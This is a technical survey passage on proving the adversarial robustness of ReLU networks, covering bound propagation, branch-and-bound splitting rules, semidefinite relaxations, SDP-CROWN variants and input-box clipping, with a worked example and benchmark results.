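Zelazny and colleagues print a final bound of 6, the true maximum, because they understate the largest value of A as 6.4. They repeat the figure in their conference slides and call the result optimal. A equals 6.4 at r2 = 2 and r3 = 0, but it rises to 6.6 at r3 = 1.

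The last 0.2 remains because A is largest at r3 = 1, where its error is 0.6, while its smallest error occurs at r3 = 0. This mismatch comes from the slopes of the upper lines, 3/5 for s2 and 2/5 for s3, so changing the constant cannot fix it. If both slopes were ½, r3 would cancel. The lines ½s2 + 1.5 and ½s3 + 1.5 are valid, and they bound the output by 2·r2 + 3, which is at most 7. The smallest error of this bound is 1, and subtracting it from 7 gives exactly 6. Together, the two shifted lines are the joint constraint on s2 and s3 from the previous section.

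The pseudocode in the paper's appendix includes another step that would give a bound of 6. Before each substitution, a MIP solver maximises the current expression, with its ReLUs intact, and the verifier keeps the best bound so far. Over the ranges of r1, r2 and r3, the largest value of ReLU(s1) + ReLU(s2) + ReLU(s3) is 6. This step avoids the mismatch because it evaluates A and E at the same point. In deeper networks it may still give a worse bound than substituting further, because it treats the previous layer's outputs as independent.

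### MiniMIP and its test

DeepMIP solves a separate minimisation problem for each ReLU layer it passes through during back-substitution, so deeper neurons require more of them. In a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, bounding every hidden neuron from both sides could take 5,600 minimisations. Zelazny and colleagues therefore propose a faster version, MiniMIP, which solves one per bound, or 1,400 in this network.

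MiniMIP substitutes as usual until the expression is a weighted sum of first-layer ReLUs. A MIP solver then maximises this sum exactly over the input region, so these ReLUs need no bounding lines. This removes all the loss from the first ReLU layer but leaves the loss from later ones. The ranges of second-layer neurons become exact, because only one ReLU layer lies behind them. In the worked network, MiniMIP finds the exact range of s1 but still bounds the output by 6.6, because the whole 0.6 error comes from the second layer.

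Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP on 1,000 images for each of four MNIST networks. They compared it with PRIMA, which bounds groups of ReLUs jointly, and with alpha-CROWN, which optimises the lower slopes by gradient. The table shows how many images each method verified as robust and the average time per image.

| Hidden layers | ε | alpha-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.026 | 207 (38 s) | 504 (123 s) | 581 (302 s) |
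| 8 of 100 | 0.026 | 223 (88 s) | 427 (252 s) | 463 (452 s) |
| 5 of 200 | 0.015 | 349 (93 s) | 652 (222 s) | 709 (801 s) |
| 8 of 200 | 0.015 | 308 (257 s) | 600 (462 s) | 625 (1,121 s) |
| Total | | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

MiniMIP proved more than twice as many images robust as alpha-CROWN, but took about 5.6 times as long. It proved 195 more than PRIMA (the text of the paper says 198) and took about 2.5 times as long. Its lead over PRIMA was 77 and 57 images on the two networks with five hidden layers, but only 36 and 25 on the two with eight. The lead is smaller on the deeper networks, as one would expect, because MiniMIP corrects only the first layer's error.

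Zelazny and colleagues wrote their own implementation of alpha-CROWN as the baseline, and MiniMIP was the same program with the MIP step added, so the comparison isolates the effect of that step well. It is less informative about running times in practice, because everything ran on CPUs and alpha-CROWN is much faster on a GPU. They report no results for the full DeepMIP, so the experiment does not show how much subtracting the errors of later layers would add.

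### Later uses of the same idea

Katz returned to the idea in 2026, with Shmuel. They look for the smallest valid constant in a joint constraint, which in effect subtracts the constraint's minimum error, but over only two or three neurons. Their method doesn't correct a whole layer at once, which makes the minimisation much easier.

Other researchers have used optimisation solvers to tighten the hidden-layer ranges before a final MIP. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) compares several sources of ranges on 85 problems. With ranges from alpha-CROWN, the final MIP solved 61 problems and the reported time was 346 seconds. With ranges from the paper's method, which solves optimisation problems over parts of the network, the MIP solved 80 and the reported time was 155 seconds. The paper's ranges took 90 seconds to compute instead of 5,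 but they reduced the time for the final MIP from 341 seconds to 65.

### How a split removes a neuron's error

When a branch-and-bound verifier splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases, the ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation and its term disappears from the error identity. The bound for the original problem is the weaker of the two cases' bounds. Each further round of splitting can double the number of cases, so choosing the right ReLUs to split saves a great deal of computation.

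In the worked network, all of the 0.6 error comes from the ReLU of s3. If this ReLU is on, the output is at most

s1 + (3/5)(s2 + 2) + s3,

and back-substitution bounds this by 6.4. If the ReLU is off, the last term vanishes and the bound is 5.4. A single split therefore lowers the overall bound from 6.6 to 6.4.

Splitting r2 would not improve the bound. Its upper line was already exact at a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, where the bound reaches 6.6, so the case with r2 on has the same bound as before. Yet r2 looks like a good candidate if we consider only how much error it could cause. Its accumulated coefficient is 2 and its largest gap is 1, so it could add as much as 2 to the bound, compared with 1.2 for the ReLU of s3.

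### How Beta-CROWN uses the split conditions

A split also restricts the inputs. For example, when the ReLU of s3 is on, s3 ≥ 0, so s2 = s3 + 2·r3 cannot be negative either. The bounds of 6.4 and 5.4 did not use this information, because ordinary back-substitution concretises over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the condition.

An LP solver can include the condition as one more constraint. *Beta-CROWN* shows how to do the same within back-substitution, by giving each condition a multiplier β ≥ 0. If s3 ≥ 0, then subtracting β·s3 from s2 can only lower it, so

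s2 ≥ s2 − β·s3 = −(1 − β)·r1 + (1 − β)·r2 + (1 + β)·r3.

For β between 0 and 1, back-substitution with slope 0 gives the right side a lower bound of −2(1 − β). At β = 0 the bound is −2, as before. At β = 1, r1 and r2 cancel and the bound is 0. Above β = 1, the bound falls below 0 again.

The ReLU of s2 is now also stable in this case, and the output equals s1 + s2 + s3 = −r1 + 3·r2, which is at most 6. The other case already had a bound of 5.4, so one split, together with its condition, proves that the exact maximum is 6.

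In practice, a verifier finds the multipliers β and the lower slopes by gradient ascent, as in GCP-CROWN, and every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. For fixed pre-activation ranges, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the triangle LP with the split conditions included. Beta-CROWN can also optimise the ranges, using additional slopes and multipliers. It shares these among the neurons of a layer to limit their number.

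Using the conditions also lets the verifier detect impossible cases. If no input satisfies all the conditions in a case, increasing the multipliers can raise a lower bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. The earlier alpha-CROWN verifier needed an LP solver to detect such cases, but branch and bound with Beta-CROWN is complete without one.

*Beta-CROWN* reports average times of 226, 118 and 6 seconds on the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 problems with the splitting rule from BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound. The earlier alpha-CROWN verifier took 695, 496 and 106 seconds, but these times come from a separate experiment, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

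The splitting rule also had a large effect on the number of cases. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the most promising candidates from BaBSR's rule, computes the bounds each split would give, and picks the split with the best bounds. With the same bounding method, FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 on Base and from 205 to 41 on Deep.

Splitting can take a verifier well past the convex relaxation barrier. *Beta-CROWN* reports a test of an adversarially trained MNIST network on 200 images at ε = 0.3. Back-substitution with fixed slopes proved 1% of the images robust, a semidefinite relaxation 43.4%, PRIMA 44.5% and Beta-CROWN 70.5%. An attack succeeded on 23.5% of the images, so no method could prove more than 76.5% robust.

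Beta-CROWN also did better than MiniMIP on what appear to be the same four MNIST networks. It proved 699, 620, 774 and 735 images robust, or 2,828 in total, averaging between 86 and 103 seconds per image. Splitting accounts for only part of this gain, because on these small networks Beta-CROWN first used a MIP solver to tighten some of the hidden-layer ranges, which its developers found helped.

### Tracking each neuron's error

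FSB must compute extra bounds to compare splits. Recording how much error each ReLU causes during the bound calculation takes less computation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) describes VeriNet, a verifier that does this with error-based symbolic interval propagation.

The method works forwards through the network. For each neuron, it keeps one linear expression in the inputs, obtained by replacing every earlier ReLU with its lower line. It also keeps an error for each earlier ReLU, which is how much the expression could change if the upper line were used instead. VeriNet uses parallel lines for ReLUs, so a new error is the vertical distance between them, −ul/(u − l). Later layers multiply it by their weights and slopes. A neuron's upper bound is the largest value of the expression plus all the positive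 errors, and its lower bound is the smallest value plus all the negative ones.

The list at the output shows how much each ReLU loosens the bounds. VeriNet scores each ReLU by how far its error lowers the lower bound on the correct class's output and raises the upper bounds on the wrong classes' outputs. It multiplies the first amount by the number of wrong classes it has not yet ruled out, because a better bound on the correct class helps against all of them. It then splits the ReLU with the highest score.

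Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, which splits ReLUs layer by layer. On fully connected MNIST networks, VeriNet was about ten times as fast on most of the robust images that required splitting. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, it proved 42 of 50 images robust at one perturbation size, while Neurify proved 37. VeriNet was thousands of times faster overall on images that were not robust, but that gain came almost entirely from a gradient search for counterexamples.

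A year later, Henriksen and Lomuscio pointed out in *DEEPSPLIT* that this score covers only the direct effect of a split. A split also shrinks the gaps of later neurons indirectly, by narrowing their ranges.

DeepSplit estimates the indirect effect from the same list of errors. In the worked network with parallel slopes, for example, the error of r1 accounts for 1 of the upper limit of 3 on s1. DeepSplit therefore treats splitting r1 as removing a third of the error at the ReLU of s1, and adds a third of that ReLU's score to the score of r1. It does the same for every later neuron, working backwards from the last hidden layer.

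The next table applies these rules to the upper bound on the worked network's output, which is 7.07 with parallel slopes. The last column gives the error at a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, where the linear bound is largest.

| ReLU | Direct score | Indirect score | Total | Error where the bound is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| r2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 0 |
| r3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
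| of s1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| of s2 | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 | 0 |
| of s3 | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.82 |

The direct score of r1 is zero because its error loosens only the lower bound on the output. But r1 also widens the ranges of s1, s2 and s3, so the indirect score reflects the possible benefit of splitting r1.

On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, DeepSplit needed an average of 8,643 cases per problem. With only the direct score, it needed 174,040 and took 13.6 times as long. Tight bounds mattered even more. DeepSplit computes ranges with both the error-tracking method and back-substitution, then uses whichever is tighter. Without back-substitution, it needed an average of about 1.47 million cases and left three of the 75 problems unsolved.

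DeepSplit's advantage over other verifiers was mostly speed. On fully connected networks from the 2020 verification competition, it was 90 times as fast as VeriNet but proved only two more properties than the next best tool (109 versus 107).

### Measuring the error where the bound fails

Henriksen and Lomuscio's two scores would both rank r2 first for splitting, although r2 adds no error at the input where the bound is largest. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring each gap at that input.

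Suppose the verifier needs a positive lower bound on the difference between two network outputs, but the bound it computes is negative. The linear bound is lowest at some corner x* of the input box, which the verifier can find from the signs of the coefficients with very little computation. It first runs the network on x*. If the true difference is also negative, x* is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, relaxation error alone makes the bound negative at x*. The score of a ReLU is then the absolute value of its accumulated coefficient times its gap at x*, which is its term in the error identity.

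However, a ReLU scores zero, whatever its gap, if the lower line replaced it. Li and colleagues reason that the verifier can still adjust lower slopes using gradients, whereas only a split can remove the gap of an upper line. On the worked network, their rule selects the ReLU of s3 for either choice of slopes.

The paper motivates the rule with two neurons that have equal coefficients and ranges of [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At x*, their values are 8 and 0, so the gaps are 1 and 2, and splitting the narrower neuron removes twice as much error. The example is a good argument against choosing by width, but a weaker one for measuring at x*, because the largest possible gaps are 1.8 and 2, and a rule based on those would also pick the second neuron. The worked network is a stronger argument for measuring at x*, since r2 has the largest possible contribution but contributes nothing there.

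Li and colleagues added the rule to alpha-beta-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR's rule and FSB. The table gives the average number of branches per problem, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR's rule | Gap at x* | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
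| MNIST, large convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On average, the new rule needed far fewer branches than BaBSR's on Deep, but more on Wide and on the MNIST network. FSB needed the fewest on all four networks and was slower than the new rule only on Deep. A few very hard problems dominate these averages. The median on Deep was only 0 branches with the new rule and 1 with BaBSR's. On Wide, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR's on 93% of problems, but it took much longer on a few of the others.

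Further tests changed one part of the score at a time. Replacing the accumulated coefficients with the network's own gradients at x* raised the average on Deep from 8 branches to about 311,000. The gradient is zero for many neurons that are off at x*, even if their upper lines contribute a large error there. Measuring the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at x* had a smaller effect, raising the average from 8 to 11 on Deep and by about half on Wide.

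Excluding lower lines from the score led to far fewer branches. When Li and colleagues included the lower lines' gaps, the average number of branches on problems that both versions solved rose from 578 to 43,855 on Base, from 227 to 1,334 on Wide, and from 9 to 976 on Deep. Across the three networks, the version with lower lines used fewer branches on only one problem.

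## Replacing the box around each layer's values, 2018 to 2026

Back-substitution builds its lines over a box that includes combinations of values no input produces. Joint constraints exclude some of these combinations for a few neurons at a time. Since 2018, researchers have also tried to enclose a whole layer's values in a set smaller than the box.

### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues call the loss from an oversized enclosing set "geometric" and the loss from the linear bound over that set "functional". Suppose we want the smallest value of a weighted sum of ReLUs, Σ cⱼ·ReLU(zⱼ). The functional loss is the sum's minimum over the enclosing set minus the highest minimum that any available linear bound has there.

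Alpha-CROWN has no functional loss over a box. The neurons vary independently there, so setting the slope to 0 at every unstable ReLU gives the linear bound the same minimum as the sum.

This result applies to one layer in isolation, so these slopes may not be the best ones for the network. In the earlier example f(a) = ReLU(a + 0.2) − 0.5a, the second term can come from an always-on neuron with pre-activation a + 1. The minimum over the box of the two pre-activations is −0.5, which slope 0 attains. Slope 0.5 gives the true minimum, 0.1, because back-substitution continues to the input, where both neurons depend on a. In Chiu and colleagues' terms, the whole difference of 0.6 is geometric, because the pre-activation pairs that can occur form a line segment and the verifier has enclosed it in a rectangle.

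### The box around a ball

Geometric loss is worst when the perturbation has a limited Euclidean size, meaning that the squares of all the changes add up to at most ρ². On an MNIST image, ρ = 0.15 lets one pixel change by 0.15, or all 784 pixels by about 0.005 each. The allowed inputs then form a ball of radius ρ. In n dimensions, the smallest box around this ball has corners √n·ρ from the centre, which is 28 times the radius for MNIST and 55 times for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values. The factor is smaller for an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. It equals the Euclidean norm of the half-lengths of the axes divided by the longest half-length, so it approaches 1 if one axis is much longer than the rest.

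Back-substitution does use the ball when it concretises at the input. The loss arises earlier, in the lines. To see this in the worked network, let a and b lie in a disc of radius 1 instead of a square. The pre-activations a + b and a − b then fill a disc of radius √2, and each ranges over [−√2, √2]. Adding the upper lines of r1 and r2 gives

s1 ≤ a + √2 ≤ 2.41,

but the true maximum of s1 is 2. As with the detached bounds that correlation caused earlier, the slope is fine and the constant is too large.

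### Semidefinite relaxations

The first remedy used a different kind of optimisation problem. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables. The relaxation collects the products of all pairs of variables in a matrix and treats each entry as a new variable, which makes every condition linear. A matrix of actual products has rank one, but that requirement is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. This weaker condition is convex and still links all the neurons to one another. The problem of optimising a linear quantity under these conditions is called a semidefinite program (SDP).

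Raghunathan and colleagues compare the SDP with the triangle LP on two neurons that are the same as r1 and r2. With a and b in [−1, 1], the true maximum of r1 + r2 is 2. The LP bounds the sum by 3, and the SDP bounds it by 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For a single ReLU, however, the triangle can be tighter. If the input z ranges over [−1, 4], the triangle allows an output of at most 0.8 at z = 0, while the SDP allows 1.

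The SDP's advantage over the LP can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer with d inputs in [−1, 1], m neurons and random weights of 1 or −1, and bound the sum of its outputs. The LP's bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, so when m equals d, the ratio of the LP's bound to the SDP's grows at least as fast as √d.

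They also tested the SDP on 1,000 MNIST images with box-shaped perturbations of ε = 0.1. On an adversarially trained network with three hidden layers, the SDP left 18% of the images unproved and the LP left all of them, while an attack succeeded on 9%. Both relaxations took their hidden-layer ranges from interval arithmetic, which may explain part of the LP's failure. But on a network with one hidden layer, where those ranges are exact, the SDP left 20% unproved and the LP 97%. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image and the LP about 5.

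*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) introduces a solver that needs less computation than earlier ones and whose memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons. On two networks not trained for verification, it raised verified accuracy under box-shaped perturbations from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) closes the remaining gap by adding constraints over many iterations. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) restricts the rank of the matrix, which makes the relaxation at least as tight as the SDP.

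*SDP-CROWN* tests this low-rank method on a small MNIST network with a Euclidean radius of 1. The method proved 53% of 200 images robust, and attacks showed that at most 54% could be. LP-ALL, which attains the convex relaxation barrier, proved 9% robust with the same pre-activation ranges. But the low-rank method took about 18 minutes per image, and the other eight networks in the test were too large for it.

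### One multiplier per layer

SDP-CROWN, introduced in 2025, brings part of this tightness to back-substitution. It keeps the slopes that alpha-CROWN would use but computes a new constant that only has to hold over a ball or ellipsoid.

The disc example shows how. Write p for a + b and q for a − b, so that p² + q² ≤ 2. The sum ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) exceeds ½(p + q) by exactly ½(|p| + |q|). For any λ > 0,

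½|p| ≤ ½λp² + 1/(8λ),

because the right side minus the left is a square times ½λ. Adding the same inequality for q shows that the excess is at most

½λ(p² + q²) + 1/(4λ) ≤ λ + 1/(4λ).

Every positive λ gives a sound constant, and λ = ½ gives the smallest, 1. So s1 ≤ a + 1 ≤ 2, and the upper bound of 2 is exact.

Suppose the values entering a layer lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Let the slope gⱼ be the coefficient of zⱼ in a linear lower bound on Σ cⱼ·ReLU(zⱼ), and let mⱼ be the smallest of cⱼ − gⱼ, gⱼ and 0. Ordinary back-substitution subtracts ρ·Σ|mⱼ| from the bound. With the best λ, SDP-CROWN subtracts ρ·√(Σmⱼ²), which can be smaller by a factor of up to √n. *SDP-CROWN* proves that, for those slopes and a ball centred on zero, subtracting any less would make the bound invalid. A verifier can optimise λ and the slopes together by gradient methods.

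SDP-CROWN also uses a ball to bound the values at each hidden layer. At each affine layer, it multiplies the radius by the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU layers don't enlarge the ball because they never move two points further apart. The product of the spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, a limit on how far the output can move per unit of input change.

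The researchers retrained every network to keep the product of its layers' spectral norms small. On the largest, a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of 200 images robust at radius 8/255, taking 73 seconds per image. At most 72.5% could have been proved robust. Alpha-CROWN proved 2.5%, while Beta-CROWN and BICCOS, which add branch and bound, proved 5% and 6% in nearly five minutes per image. Multiplying the spectral norms proved 47.5% in about a second. Such training favours any method based on Lipschitz constants, and it can reduce accuracy. The small MNIST network classifies only 79% of unmodified images correctly.

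### Keeping the linear map

On ordinary networks, the enclosing balls and ellipsoids soon become too large. Suppose two neurons compute a + 0.1b and a − 0.1b, with (a, b) in a disc of radius 1. Their values form a thin, tilted ellipse. SDP-CROWN uses only ellipsoids whose axes line up with the coordinates, so it encloses these values in a disc of radius √2, which is ten times too wide across the thin direction. In general, this factor is the condition number of the suitably rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. The enlargement compounds through deeper layers. For one normally trained MNIST network in Chiu and colleagues' tests, the product of the layers' spectral norms is 1,132.

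Their 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, therefore keeps the map. It describes a layer's values as all points Wx + b, where W and b are the layer's weights and constants and x lies in an ellipsoid around the previous layer's values. The verifier intersects this set with the ranges and the axis-aligned ellipsoid it already had. If the inputs form a ball, the description of the first layer's values is exact. For later layers, the description's only error comes from the ellipsoid around the previous layer's values.

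The new bound also has free slopes. In ordinary back-substitution, the range of a ReLU's input fixes the slope of its upper line, and SDP-CROWN uses the same slope. This loosens the bound when the ball is not centred on zero. For example, let (x, y) lie within distance 1 of (0.5, 0). The largest value of ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is 0.5 + √2, or about 1.91. The ranges of x and y are [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1], so the upper lines of the triangle relaxations have slopes of 0.75 and 0.5 and give a bound of 2.15. Keeping those slopes and shrinking the constant to fit the disc gives 1.96. Also changing the slope for x to 0.5 gives the exact maximum.

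For a whole layer, the bound has the form

Σ cⱼ·ReLU(zⱼ) ≥ Σ gⱼzⱼ + h,

with

h = −Σ τⱼqⱼ − ½[η + G + Σ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)].

Here ẑ is the centre of the set. Each neuron has a multiplier λⱼ, which plays the same part as λ in the disc example, and a multiplier τⱼ for the triangle's upper line, pⱼzⱼ + qⱼ. One further multiplier, η, belongs to the axis-aligned ellipsoid. The number φⱼ is the smallest of

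cⱼ − gⱼ − τⱼ(pⱼ − 1) − λⱼẑⱼ,  gⱼ + τⱼpⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ  and 0.

The affine map enters through G, which must be at least Σ(λⱼ − η/dⱼ²)(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² at every point of the affine image. Here dⱼ are the half-lengths of the axis-aligned ellipsoid's axes. In the disc example, the corresponding quantity was λ(p² + q²).

The smallest valid G is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M built from W and the multipliers (or 0, if that is larger). Enforcing this exactly would mean solving a large SDP at every step. Chiu and colleagues use a limit based on row sums instead. With a positive scale lᵢ for each input of the layer, they compute

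γᵢ = max(0, Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)·|Mᵢⱼ|), summed over j ≠ i,

and take G to be the largest γᵢ. This is valid for any positive scales. For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), equal scales give 5, while the best scales give 4.30, the exact eigenvalue. The limit can remain loose when off-diagonal entries have mixed signs, because it ignores cancellation.

Row sums work well for convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on only a small window of the image. Two inputs interact in M only if some window contains both, so with 4 × 4 windows each position interacts with at most a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. A GPU can compute these entries without storing the full matrix.

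The rest of back-substitution stays the same. If Bₖ(c) denotes the proved lower bound on a weighted sum c of the outputs of layer k, then

Bₖ(c) = max over g and the multipliers of [Bₖ₋₁(Wᵀg) + g·b + h].

Here Wᵀg contains the coefficients for the layer before, and the verifier adjusts g and the multipliers by gradient steps.

### Results under Euclidean perturbations

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and used attacks to find an upper bound on verified accuracy. BICCOS and the branch-and-bound version of the new method had a time limit of 150 seconds per image. The table gives verified accuracy and average time for four of the 14 networks.

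| Network and radius | alpha-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branch and bound | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, normal training, 0.15 | 3% (2.3 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, normal training, 8/255 | 5% (2.3 s) | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
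| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, small Lipschitz constant, 8/255 | 2.5% (11 s) | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) | 72.5% |

On the first network, the new bound proved 27 percentage points more than SDP-CROWN and took less than two seconds longer per image. It also did much better than BICCOS without splitting any ReLUs, so the shape of the enclosing set mattered more than branching on this network. Adding branch and bound gained another 17.5 points. To keep that search fast, the verifier computes the multipliers for the affine image once at the start and reuses them in every subproblem.

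In an ablation that separates the changes, Chiu and colleagues averaged the lower bounds over 20 images and all nine wrong classes for each image. On networks without Lipschitz training, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bound, adding the affine image with equal scales tightened it further, and optimising the scales gave the tightest bound. The advantage grew with the radius. On the Lipschitz-trained networks, these versions gave nearly the same bounds. The verifier used the same propagated balls as SDP-CROWN on those networks, so the gain of 3 points on ConvLarge probably comes from the free slopes.

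In these experiments, the networks without Lipschitz training have at most about 6,200 ReLUs, and the verifier applied the affine image only to their first layer. ConvLarge is ten times as large, but its result provides little evidence about the affine image. The method supports only ReLU networks so far.

Chiu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for box-shaped perturbations but report no experiments with it. In the worked network with its original square of inputs, their formula gives s1 ≤ a + √2, which is at most 2.41. This is tighter than the bound of 3 from separate triangles, but the joint constraint on r1 and r2 gives the exact value of 2.

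### Clipping the input box

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues introduced domain clipping, another way to shrink the set. It keeps the box but uses linear bounds the verifier has already computed to cut away parts that no longer matter. Researchers have tested it on box-shaped inputs.

Suppose the property is that the worked network's output stays below 6.5. Back-substitution gave the bound a − b + c/10 + 4.5, which reaches 6.6 and so fails. But it does prove the property wherever it is below 6.5, so only inputs with

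a − b + c/10 ≥ 2

remain. To limit a, set the other inputs to the values that make the condition easiest to satisfy, b = −1 and c = 1. This gives a ≥ 0.9. In the same way, b ≤ −0.9 and c ≥ 0. The remaining box has 1/800 of the original volume. In it, every ReLU except r1 is stable, and the output equals 3·r2 − r1, which is at most 6. One clip and a second pass prove the property without a split.

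Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For a single condition, it finds the smallest box containing the remaining inputs, in time proportional to the number of input dimensions. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds over the new box instead of repeating back-substitution. In one example, re-evaluation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for back-substitution.

A split also supplies a condition, but the smallest box around the remaining region may be no smaller than before. If r1 is on, then a + b ≥ 0, which removes half of the square for a and b but leaves the surrounding box unchanged. Complete clipping instead applies the condition directly to each neuron's bound, which raises the minimum of 2a + b, for example, from −3 to −1. With one condition, there is a single multiplier to choose, and the verifier finds its best value exactly by sorting the points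 where a coefficient changes sign. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a comparison on real problems, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while an LP solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

The next table shows the number of subproblems and, in brackets, the total time on three benchmark sets where the verifier splits the input box. In the relaxed version, the verifier clips after splitting, so both halves can use the condition from their parent.

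| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC controllers | 142.3 million (115 s) | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on nn4sys the extra work per subproblem made it slower than no clipping. Clipping hardly changed the number of properties proved on these sets. But on a harder problem, a stability proof for a simulated quadrotor over a large range of states, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and the unmodified verifier both ran out of time after three days.

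The gains are smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs instead. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of verified CIFAR-100 problems from 121 to 131, out of at most 168 that could be verified. On CNN-B, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised verified accuracy only from 51% to 51.5%, against an upper bound of 65%.
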